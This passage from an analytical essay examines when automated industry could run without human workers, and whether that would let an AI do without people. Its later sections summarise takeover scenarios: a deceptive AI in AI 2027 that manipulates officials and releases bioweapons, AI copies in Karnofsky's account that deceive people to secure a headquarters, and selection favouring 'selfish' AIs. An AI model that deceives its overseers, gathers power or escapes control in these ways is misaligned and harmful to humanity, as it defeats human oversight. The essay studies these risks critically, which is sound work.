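Brooks also argues that robots lack the touch data they need to learn dexterity. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from huge collections of data, and engineers already knew how to record speech, pictures and text so that a person far away could understand them. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. There is no established way to capture, store and replay touch. Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoid robots, use video of people at work, which Brooks thinks leaves out much of what hands do. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has a commercial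 interest, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids are coming.

One reply is that robots can use senses that people lack. Self-driving cars make up for the limits of their cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a robot hand could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. Brooks accepts this possibility, and says in answer to readers' comments that he is arguing only against training with ordinary cameras alone. He also describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements, and its touch sensors record its contact with objects. This produces some of the data that Brooks says is missing, though he considers it a long way from human touch.

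Another reply is that most production may not need a good hand. Engineers developed the gripper with two parallel fingers in the mid-1960s, and Brooks says it is still the dominant robot hand. He adds that nobody has solved the problem of building jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. But factory robots have worked without a good hand for about sixty years. Brooks himself cites Holson's list of tasks that robots could not do, and robots with simple grippers soon managed most of them.

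More importantly, Brooks is only attacking the idea that humanoids can step into human jobs without anyone changing how the work is done. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who holds down a job, Brooks answered that people without arms also live full lives but cannot do factory jobs unless someone restructures the work. An AI that builds its own factories could restructure the work, as in Binder's example of a welding torch bolted to the machine. Even Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after somebody redesigns the world's machines with bigger knobs.

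Brooks's argument is good evidence against humanoids soon replacing people in existing workplaces, but much weaker evidence that people will stay necessary in new ones. He expects plenty of robots in 15 years, many with wheels, grippers or suction cups. Hands may matter longest in repair work. Brooks mentions the ability to reach into a space one cannot see, recognise the objects there by feel and pull out the right one. Mechanics do this constantly, and designers can avoid the need for it only in machines they design from scratch.

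### Robots that break down every week

Lee thinks durability is at least as great an obstacle as dexterity. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. Even with clever software, nobody would buy a robot like the one Lee imagines, which has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has failed.

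Lee's real example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots he went to see at George Mason University six years before the debate. The robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote at the time that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots have not appeared everywhere. Lee says he cannot tell exactly why, but he suspects some combination of unreliable machines, maintenance work and thin profits. He does not think the hardware needed any major breakthrough.

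The case supports Lee's general warning that a working robot can take many years to spread. It is weaker evidence about a closed loop, because lunch delivery earns little and its customers have cheap alternatives. A robot that helped build chip plants during a shortage would be worth far more, so its owner could afford more repairs. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, is a better example for Lee. Its cars work and the market is large, yet he expects the company to need years more to build the cars, win approval and replace most taxi drivers.

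Frequent breakdowns matter more if people do the repairs than if robots do. Suppose an industry has a million robots, each robot fails once a week, and each repair takes ten hours. If people do the work, the industry needs 250,000 full-time mechanics, plus another 250,000 for each additional million robots. If robots do it, repairs take up about 6% of the robots' total hours, and the system can carry on despite that loss, provided it can also make the spare parts. Lee accepts a version of this point. He says an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that fail every week by continually fixing or replacing them, but he objects that a whole economy needs tens of millions.

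The number of failures may matter less than whether the machines can do their own repairs. Good design helps, because a robot with bolt-on arms and two-fingered grippers is easier to fix than one with a delicate hand. But somebody also has to repair the furnaces, pumps and conveyors, including many that weren't designed for robots to repair.

Lee's doubts about durability also explain why he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen. Living tissue heals itself, and he knows of no way to manufacture steel and plastic that do. He compares this with flight, where aircraft outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Still, aircraft became useful without landing on branches, and a factory can similarly replace a worn finger instead of healing it. Lee says he is not sure of his argument.

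### The last few per cent of each job

Even if robots improve quickly, Lee expects the cheapest arrangement for most tasks to include a person. A company can often buy a simple robot that is bolted to the floor and does 90% of a task, then pay someone to carry parts to it. A humanoid that could fetch the parts would cost more and break more often. Lee therefore predicts that companies will automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest and expand production this way. He treats humanoids as the indicator to watch. If robotics advances quickly but few humanoids appear, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. If humanoids take over a growing share of all jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

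Binder replies that freed workers would move to whatever work remained. If 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, five to each, and machines take over 19, all 100 can do the last one, which gives his twentyfold growth. If machines took over 99% of the work, the limit would be a hundredfold. The calculation assumes that workers can learn the remaining task and get to where it is, and that there are enough machines for everything else.

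Lee answers that the remaining tasks are scattered. People have to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and move through crawl spaces to connect it. If the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the robots cannot.

By a rough calculation, scattering reduces the growth that Binder expects, most of all at small sites, but still leaves room for a lot of it. If a mine runs day and night with 100 workers and robots take over 99% of the work, the remaining work would occupy only one person. But if that work comes up at unpredictable times and cannot wait, somebody has to be there at all hours. An employee covers only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so filling that post takes 4.4 workers. The mine then needs about a twenty-third of its old workforce instead of a hundredth. At a site that began with 20 workers,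 the same post takes 22% of the old workforce, so the original 20 workers could staff only four or five such sites. Companies could soften the effect by building larger sites, sharing a travelling crew or letting a fault wait until morning.

It matters much more if the question is whether the machines could survive without people. Cotra suggests that a few thousand humans might be enough to support a population of AI systems with millions of robots. At 4.4 workers a post, 5,000 people could staff one post at each of about 1,100 sites, far fewer than the mines, smelters, power plants and parts factories of a large industrial country. A machine economy stripped to essentials might have far fewer sites than such a country. Lee thinks the number of people needed would be well above thousands, but doesn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

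Binder's calculations do not test his expectation that AI would automate the last tasks before production had grown twentyfold, because *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, which models the change from today's economy to an automated one, assumes that robots and AI replace every worker from the start. If machines run for the same hours as they do now, the output of electricity and other utilities in the model grows eightfold in a little under eight years. Twentyfold growth would then take nine or ten years, so for his expectation to hold, AI would have to automate the last tasks within about a decade of matching human workers.

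Self-driving cars are a reason to doubt that the last tasks will be automated quickly. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which means making a hundred times fewer mistakes. The remaining tasks would be the ones machines had already failed at, so progress on earlier tasks is a poor guide to how long these will take. However, AI researchers had no AI workers to help them with Waymo's problem, and Binder assumes an AI that can do every remote job.

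### What weak links do to output

Economists have a formal model of how a few stubborn tasks can hold back everything else. Its most detailed application to AI comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, treat the economy as a collection of tasks that all have to be done, and call the scarce ones weak links. In its simplest form, with *Y*ᵢ for the amount of task *i* and *Y* for total output, the model is

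*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, the tasks are like car wheels and engines, where extra wheels are useless without extra engines. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti assume a value of 0.3.

The arithmetic is easiest at 0.5, where the formula for two tasks becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂. If machines and people each supply 2 units of their own task, output is 1. If the machines become infinitely productive while people still supply 2 units, output rises only to 2.

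Jones and Tonetti derive a general rule for this. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of all costs, output grows by a factor of (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). The rule gives these results:

| Tasks with unlimited machine output | Share of costs | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | × 1.01 | × 1.02 |
| All mental work | 33% | × 1.19 | × 1.5 |
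| Everything except a last 5% | 95% | × 3.6 | × 20 |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, perfectly automating all mental work would thus raise output by less than a fifth. If people always have to do the last 5%, output stays finite, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at that work, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

The rule assumes that people do only as much of the remaining work as before, whereas Binder argues that they would do far more of it, so the rule does not refute him. In an appendix, Jones and Tonetti consider a simplified case where all labour concentrates on the tasks that machines cannot do. With unlimited machines for 95% of the tasks, output is 20^(1/(1−σ)) times what people would produce with no automation. That is about 72 times at a σ of 0.3 and 400 times at 0.5. Even at zero, where no task can make up for another, it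 is 20 times, which is exactly Binder's figure, so his reasoning is a special case of their model.

The two sides also mean different things by "5% of tasks". Binder starts from the work people do now. Jones and Tonetti count every task, including those that machines took over long ago, and estimate that machines did 81% of them in 2023. By their count, if 5% of tasks stayed with people permanently, those tasks would make up about a quarter of the work people do now. Moving all of today's workers to those tasks would give each one about four times as much labour, rather than 20 times.

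The slow forecasts come mainly from the assumed pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which machines improve relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, the rate they estimate for American business since 1950. Incomes in 2060 are then only 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration in growth. For the next 75 years, it hardly matters whether people keep 3% of the tasks forever or lose them all. In a second simulation, every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry, at 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) draws the general lesson in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so the large gains come late.

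The evidence for weak links is better than the evidence for the dates. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti cite surveys of research that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at around 0.5. They add that the share of American business income going to computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen. The dates depend on how fast machines have taken over tasks in the past, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT to assess long lists of tasks. If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's answer, their estimate for American business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They call the paper preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

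History may also be a poor guide to AI that can do every remote job. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since their numbers could grow with investment in AI and relieve the shortage of human labour. Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones in the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones was presenting by then, and attributes the difference to automation happening sooner.

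Binder is right if AI takes over most industrial tasks at about the same time and the displaced workers can get to the remaining jobs and learn them. Production could then grow many times over with people still involved. Jones and Tonetti's forecast of slow acceleration is better if machines take over tasks one by one at roughly the historical pace, or if displaced office workers cannot do the remaining jobs.

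Only some of their weak links would also limit a machine economy. The tasks they expect people to keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only work like the rewiring is part of the loop, and the model does not cover whether a machine could learn it.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

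Lee's remaining argument is that chipmaking depends on knowledge that no textbook contains. He imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the chip plants running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. An AI that inherited the plants would face the same difficulty, and Lee believes that many other industries also depend on such knowledge.

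As the previous section explained, Cotra replies that AI could be trained on the workers' tasks and could learn quickly by trial and error. Lee questions whether the training would be worthwhile. He expects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work and that the remaining workers are there largely to fix machines, day and night. Removing them would save wages but might not make the plant much faster. He agrees with Cotra that opening more plants would be profitable, and says that if expertise is what is hard to move from Taiwan to America, a shortage of it may be the real obstacle to building them. This partly supports Cotra, because such a shortage would give companies a strong reason to record what their experts know.

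The thought experiment also removes all the experts at once. In Cotra's forecast, they stay for years while AI systems work beside them, see faults occur and watch how people fix them. Lee concedes that by then some AI might hold all the information the others need. Suddenly losing its human workers would be a serious problem for an AI halfway through this process, but less of one for an AI that had already taken over their jobs.

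Each of Cotra's replies has a weak point. Training on the work requires a record of it, and where the skill lies in a mechanic's fingers, that record is hard to make because, as Brooks points out, nobody has a standard way to store touch. Learning by trial and error needs no record, but it is slow where each trial uses up an expensive batch or risks damaging a machine, and it requires equipment that still runs well enough to practise on. How long this would take depends on how well future AI learns from a few attempts, and Cotra and Lee disagree more about that than about chip plants.

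## The case that a closed loop would free an AI from needing humans

Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world. When the loop closes matters to her because an AI that still needs people could not kill them all without destroying itself. She therefore defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could make copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

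The word "indefinitely" makes this definition demanding. The machines could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those gains would run out, and they would then need more chips, buildings and power. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for exhausted ores, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra expects this to take new science. She does not require the AI to become more intelligent along the way, though she thinks it would.

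Cotra's test also requires the machines to be in place before the people die, so it depends on deployment as well as ability. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier proposed a similar test for AGI. In a post that ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reproduces, he asks whether an AI with a robot body could carry on civilisation if all humans disappeared. His test assumes the robot body and so measures only ability, which means an AI could pass it years before passing Cotra's. He admits that his threshold is very hard to measure. Cotra's would also be hard to measure, because she expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still help here and there, and nobody can tell whether those people are replaceable.

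Self-sufficiency and loop closure usually go together, but either can occur without the other. If ordinary control software runs a closed set of factories, an AI in a distant data centre depends on people as much as before. It becomes independent only if it controls the factories and they supply its chips and power. An AI might also survive without humans while the loop is still open, if it could build the missing machines before its supplies ran out. If it could not make chips and a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year, it would still have 59% of them after five years, and it might have a chip plant running by then. Having nobody to run the power stations would be a far more urgent problem, because a data centre stops as soon as it loses electricity.

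### The threat argument

The argument that closure makes AI more dangerous has four premises:

1. An AI has goals at odds with ours and would pursue them at our expense if it could.
2. The AI depends on human workers for its chips, power and repairs.
3. If the AI killed those workers early, it would soon stop running and fail to achieve its goals.
4. Loop closure ends this dependence, and so removes a reason for the AI to leave people alive.

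Closure reduces what an AI would lose by acting on hostile or indifferent goals, but it has no bearing on which goals the AI has. An AI gains no new reason to harm anyone when its factory becomes able to make its own ball bearings, and an AI that wanted people to thrive could be both self-sufficient and harmless. The argument therefore depends on developers producing an AI with hostile or indifferent goals, and whether they will is a separate debate. Machines might also displace people without any hostile goal, but that is a different argument.

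The restraint also works only on an AI that plans ahead and needs to survive to get what it wants. An AI whose goal was complete once people were dead would have no reason to wait, and neither would one that wrongly believed it could manage alone. *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives a reason to expect that a dangerous AI would care about its future. In the story, individual copies of the AI do not mind being shut down, since this is routine in research, but the copies as a group try to survive and gain influence because survival helps with nearly all their other goals. This is plausible for an AI with large, long-term projects, which is the kind Cotra worries about.

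An AI would also need the means to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, led a small team that studied how AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things an AI would need. It must have extinction as an objective, control key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help it and hide what it is doing, and be able to carry on without people. The Sociable, in a news item about the team's report, describes the last requirement as operating "without human maintainers". Loop closure would provide that ability. It might also provide some of the physical systems, since an AI that had its own chemical plants would not need to take over existing ones.

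Vermeer argues that an AI would have to outlast human society to kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to find the survivors after society had collapsed, which it could not do if its power had failed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not need to hurry, because once people had lost control it would have billions of years to carry out its plan. But it could wait that long only if something kept its machines running, such as a closed loop or people who still worked for it.

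### Taking over before the loop closes

An AI could rule people while still depending on them, just as every human ruler has depended on farmers, soldiers and builders. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world and keep it while people still did key physical tasks. Cotra also suggests that an AI might escape this dependence by tricking or forcing some humans into building the infrastructure it needs, perhaps in secret.

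*AI 2027* describes in detail how this might happen. In its fictional scenario, an American company called OpenBrain develops an AI, Agent-4, with hidden goals of its own. Safety researchers find signs that it is working against them, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

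Agent-5 gains power by being useful. It advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, shades its advice to suit its own plans and quietly arranges favours between politicians. It might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only if it were extremely sure it wouldn't get caught. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they deliberately avoid assuming that a clever enough AI could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 does not attempt an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug" at the end of 2027. Even so, the story describes this as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

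At that point the robot industry does not exist. It begins in 2028, when the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, create special economic zones where the AI plans production and governments waive most rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs every detail of their work on factory construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Existing factories switch to making robots, much as factories switched products in the Second World War. The robots help to build better factories, which make better robots. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

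These zones are not yet a closed loop, because they still trade with the rest of the economy. Even in 2029, after the American and Chinese systems have merged into a single AI, a few human industries still supply goods to the robots. By 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and people are in the way. The AI releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill most of the survivors. Its robots then spread through the solar system, so the loop must have closed by then, though the story gives no exact date.

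In the story, people lose control about two and a half years before the AI kills them. The robot industry makes people unnecessary, supplies weapons and creates the land shortage that gives the AI its motive for killing them, but it does not cause the loss of control. Someone could therefore reject the story's fast industrial growth and still accept that an AI might capture a government first. The story is weakest earlier, when nearly everyone in power trusts an AI that some of their own researchers have accused of deceiving them. A scenario can show that its steps fit together, but it provides little evidence that they will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and they have since moved some of their forecasts to later dates.

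### Outnumbering people

The AI in *AI 2027* is far more intelligent than any human. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without this advantage. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he sets motives aside and asks what would happen if AI systems about as capable as a human remote worker all tried to overthrow humanity together. He thinks they could win through numbers and resources.

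His estimate starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations, and that one copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Whoever trained it could use the same amount of computing to run

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of AI work,

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run around 300 million copies for a year, equal to some 6% of the world's working-age population. If running a copy took ten times as much computing and nothing else changed, the number would fall to 30 million, which would still be a huge workforce. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on each one.

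People could still switch off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects them to find a way around it. They could behave well while businesses and armies came to rely on them, just as people planning a revolution mostly avoid hopeless early attacks. Meanwhile, they would try to obtain a "headquarters", a property where they could safely run computers and build robots. They might use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent it for them, so that on paper it belonged to a human. They might also make a company's computers appear to be doing the company's work, or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, countries would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small states today.

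Such a headquarters could buy chips and machines like any other customer, so it would not be a closed loop. But it would need a lot of electricity. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses one kilowatt including cooling, a million copies would need 100,000 chips and 100 megawatts. All 300 million would need 30 gigawatts, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors. Better chips would reduce these figures, and a smaller group might well hide inside a data centre. But most of the copies would have to run in large facilities, and people would know where these were and how they were powered. Karnofsky's argument depends on people being deceived, or being unwilling or afraid to shut the facilities down.

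A rapidly growing AI population would also need more computers. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman and his host discuss a finding that the density of transistors on chips rose by about 35% a year while the number of researchers needed rose by only 7%. At those rates, computing power doubles four to five times for each doubling of researchers. If AI systems did the research, the extra computing power could run more AI researchers, who would improve chips further. Shulman adds that computing power must be able to replace every input the process needs, because any input it cannot replace eventually becomes a bottleneck. AI researchers can improve the design of a chip, but people or machines still have to build the chip plant and the power station, so the process eventually runs into the problem of physical closure.

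Karnofsky quotes Shulman as saying that if people restricted AI to a small share of the world's computers, the rest would be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because a single AI that broke into some of them could copy itself and recruit human helpers. Karnofsky's and Shulman's accounts are not independent of each other or of Cotra's, since Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussing the post and takes the estimate of the AI population from an earlier report by Cotra.

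### How many people an AI would need

There may be a long stage before a closed loop in which an AI needs some people but far fewer than now. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep the world's AI systems running. In the debate, Cotra and Lee discuss milestones short of self-sufficiency, which differ in how many people an AI needs and whether those people must be experts or could follow the AI's instructions. Cotra's example is an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces. She thinks milestones like this will probably matter more to policymakers than full self-sufficiency.

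The number of workers an AI needs determines how it could get them. Tens of millions are the workforce of a large country. To control that many people against their will, an AI would need something like a state, with police and informers, and it could hardly keep its intentions secret. A few thousand could belong to a single company, a cult or a prison camp. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

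A project with fewer workers is easier to keep secret. If each worker has a one in 10,000 chance per year of exposing or sabotaging the project, then with 1,000 workers there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them does so in a given year. With 10 million workers, about a thousand would do so each year. The risk would be lower if people gladly worked for the AI.

Lee doubts that thousands of workers would ever be enough. He agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing workers through earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he thinks, or at least hopes, that people wouldn't put up with it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, because the jobs that robots can't finish are so scattered. If each site has one post staffed around the clock, which takes 4.4 workers, 20 million people could cover about 4.5 million sites,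 while 5,000 could cover about 1,100.

The workers would also need food, clothing and medicine. If machines did not supply these, the AI would have to keep more people alive to support the workers, and still more to support those people. If supporting each person took half of another person's labour, 5,000 workers would require a population of 10,000, by the same arithmetic as NASA's growing list of parts. Children and old people would add to this number. Machines might do much of the farming, but counting only the workers in mines and chip plants would give too low a total.

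Whether Cotra's few thousand would be enough depends mainly on how many separate sites an AI needs, which nobody has counted. An AI trying only to survive might need far fewer sites than one trying to keep growing. Lee's number is more plausible for a supply chain like today's.

On either view, dependence protects only as many people as the machines need. If 5,000 workers were enough, an AI with no concern for people would have little use for the other eight billion. Even 100 million workers would be only a little over 1% of humanity. Killing the rest would be difficult, because a pathogen would have to spare the useful workers wherever they lived, and the survivors might refuse to go on working. Even so, the protection would weaken long before the loop closed. An AI would need the last few workers until the loop closed fully, but it could become able to keep running after a catastrophe that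 killed almost everyone else before then.

### What people would still control when the loop closes

A self-sufficient AI might still be weak. In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels of automation, defined by what would happen if people stopped working in an industry. At "adequacy", output would collapse, but machines could keep some production going. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because the machines would no longer spend time and resources on them. Chess has already reached this level, since a human partner adds nothing to the best chess programs.

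When Cotra applies these levels to the production of AI, including its chips and power plants, bare self-sufficiency comes near the beginning. An AI that killed everyone at that point might survive with a small fraction of its industry. If production fell by 95%, for example, and the remaining machines doubled their output every two years, they would need almost nine years to recover. An AI with ambitious goals would therefore have a good reason to keep people working for longer. But waiting would also be risky, since people might discover its goals, retrain it or build a rival.

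Supremacy in AI production is much more alarming. Cotra argues that machines would by then have mastered so many physical and scientific skills that humans would be worse than useless in any contest with a measurable physical result, such as mining ore, launching a rocket or blowing something up. She expects every country to rely entirely on automated armed forces at this stage, and thinks AI systems could then easily take over the world if they wanted to. The claim about skills is reasonable, but fully automating the armed forces would be a political choice. A government could keep people in command of slower, less effective weapons, although it would fear losing to one that did not.

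The most serious objection to the threat argument is that, in the years between these two points, people could use force against an industry that no longer needed their labour. When the loop first closes, they would still hold nearly all the world's weapons and territory, and most of its power supply. The closed industry would consist of mines, smelters, power stations and chip plants, which are large, immobile and easy to see from the air. Cutting it off from the public grid might not work, since a closed loop generates its own power, but an army could occupy or bomb its power stations.

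Karnofsky answers that AI systems would avoid a fight until they expected to win, and in *AI 2027* governments hand over their weapons voluntarily. Both are possible, but in each case the AI's security comes from weapons, or from people who trust the AI or depend on it, rather than from the closed loop. Closure would add endurance, because people could no longer defeat the machines by going on strike or refusing to sell them parts. They would have to agree to use force against factories that might be producing much of what they lived on.

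Another objection, from Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), is that the scenario gives one side extraordinary new technology and leaves the other with roughly what it has today. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters that stop airborne diseases. He also expects wearable devices that could protect people from infections as they occur. With these defenses, he argues, a biological attack would be very unlikely to kill everyone cleanly.

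Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that he could imagine a messy war instead of a single clean strike, and that a friendly AI only slightly behind the strongest one could prepare defences in time. But he expects the first very powerful AI to use its lead to prevent rivals from arising, and thinks even a six-month lead might be too long to overcome. Tom Davidson replies in the same discussion that six months matters much less if an AI needs several years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, adds that having several powerful AIs would not help if all their goals conflicted with ours, because they could cooperate against people and divide the gains.

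Davidson's reply is convincing if an AI has to build its own industry before it can act, because mines and power stations take time to build and people can see them being built. It is weaker if the AI already controls governments, or if people are building the factories for it. A messy war would also be a harder test than the thought experiment in Cotra's definition, where people vanish and leave every machine intact. An AI at war would have to repair and replace its machines faster than people destroyed them.

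## The case that self-reproducing machines would be a form of life that displaces humans

Unlike the threat argument, which assumes an AI with hostile or indifferent goals, an older argument does not require the machines to have goals. According to this argument, machines able to reproduce would be a new form of life, and they would displace people as a fast-growing plant displaces a slow one in the same field. Either claim could be true without the other. Machines could count as living things and share the planet with us indefinitely, or they could displace us without meeting any definition of life.

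### From Butler's letter to natural selection among AIs

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He began with the simplest "mechanical life", such as the lever and the pulley, and asked where its development would lead. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

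Butler's letter, collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, already contains the idea of loop closure. Butler expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat us well because they would need us to feed them, repair them and build their young. But he thought this dependence would end once machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he noted that people already used machinery to make machinery. His remedy was to destroy every machine immediately. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-replicators, scholars still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

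Others had similar ideas at about the same time. In 1860 the botanist Asa Gray compared natural selection to the improvement of boats, and remarked that useful variations would spread by themselves "if boats could engender". Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, imagined a machine that made others like itself with slight accidental differences. Those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest, so natural selection would act on them too. The narrator of George Eliot's last book, from 1879, fears that machines will learn to supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and will replace humanity without ever being conscious.

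A century later, the roboticist Hans Moravec turned these speculations into a forecast. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that machines would sooner or later handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". He called this a "genetic takeover", because culture would then pass from machine to machine without needing human bodies or genes. He thought the machines of his day were simple and needed constant human care, but expected them to become as complex as people within the next century. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he compared industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. Freitas and Merkle report that he later expected robots to design and build factories for improved versions of themselves by 2040, with business competition driving the change until machines did all industrial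 work.

Taylor and Dorin open *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the first chapter of their history, with a bolder prediction. In 1991, Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin wrote that within a century the Earth would probably have "living organisms originally designed in large part by humans", able to reproduce and evolve. The forecasts from 2025 and 2026 in earlier sections mostly treat the same process as a form of economic growth. Cotra's test, for example, is close to Moravec's condition for a genetic takeover, but she uses it to judge whether an AI still needs people, not whether it is alive.

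The most detailed recent version of the evolutionary argument concerns software. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread faster than others.

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all three. Companies, he says, will build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whichever work best. He expects the winners to be "selfish", meaning only that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males, and the habit persists because it leaves those lions with more offspring. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says more flatly that "AIs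 will simply be more fit than humans", but it draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper and so adds no independent support.

### Testing a factory against the criteria for life

Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but most lists of criteria include using energy to maintain oneself, reproducing, and passing on variations that affect survival. Fire shows why the first two are not enough. It uses energy, keeps its form for a while and starts new fires, but it cannot evolve because new fires inherit nothing from the fires that started them. A fire that began with lightning, for example, burns no differently from one that began with a match.

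A closed factory system would meet the energy criterion because it would use some of the sunlight or fuel it took in to replace worn bearings and repair furnaces, much as an animal uses food to replace its cells. It would also reproduce, although no single machine in it would. Butler addressed this difficulty in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) by comparing a complicated machine to a city or a society. He pointed out that bees help other species to reproduce and that ant colonies leave reproduction to a few members. A worker ant is alive even though only the colony as a whole can produce another colony.

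Whether a factory counts as alive depends partly on how much of what it needs it can make itself. A factory that imports its chips resembles a virus, which can multiply only by using a host's cells, and biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive. But depending on its surroundings doesn't by itself rule a factory out, since every organism does the same.

It is much less certain that factories would pass on variations. Taylor and Dorin's classification of self-replicators helps in judging this. In their terms, a standard-replicator only makes faithful copies of itself. An evo-replicator makes copies that differ in heritable ways, so natural selection can change the population. A maker-replicator produces other goods as well as copies, and its engineers usually try to stop it from evolving. NASA's lunar factory was a maker-replicator, as are the robot factories that Binder, Davidson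 and Hadshar describe. Von Neumann's design could both manufacture and evolve, because it passed on any change to its tape.

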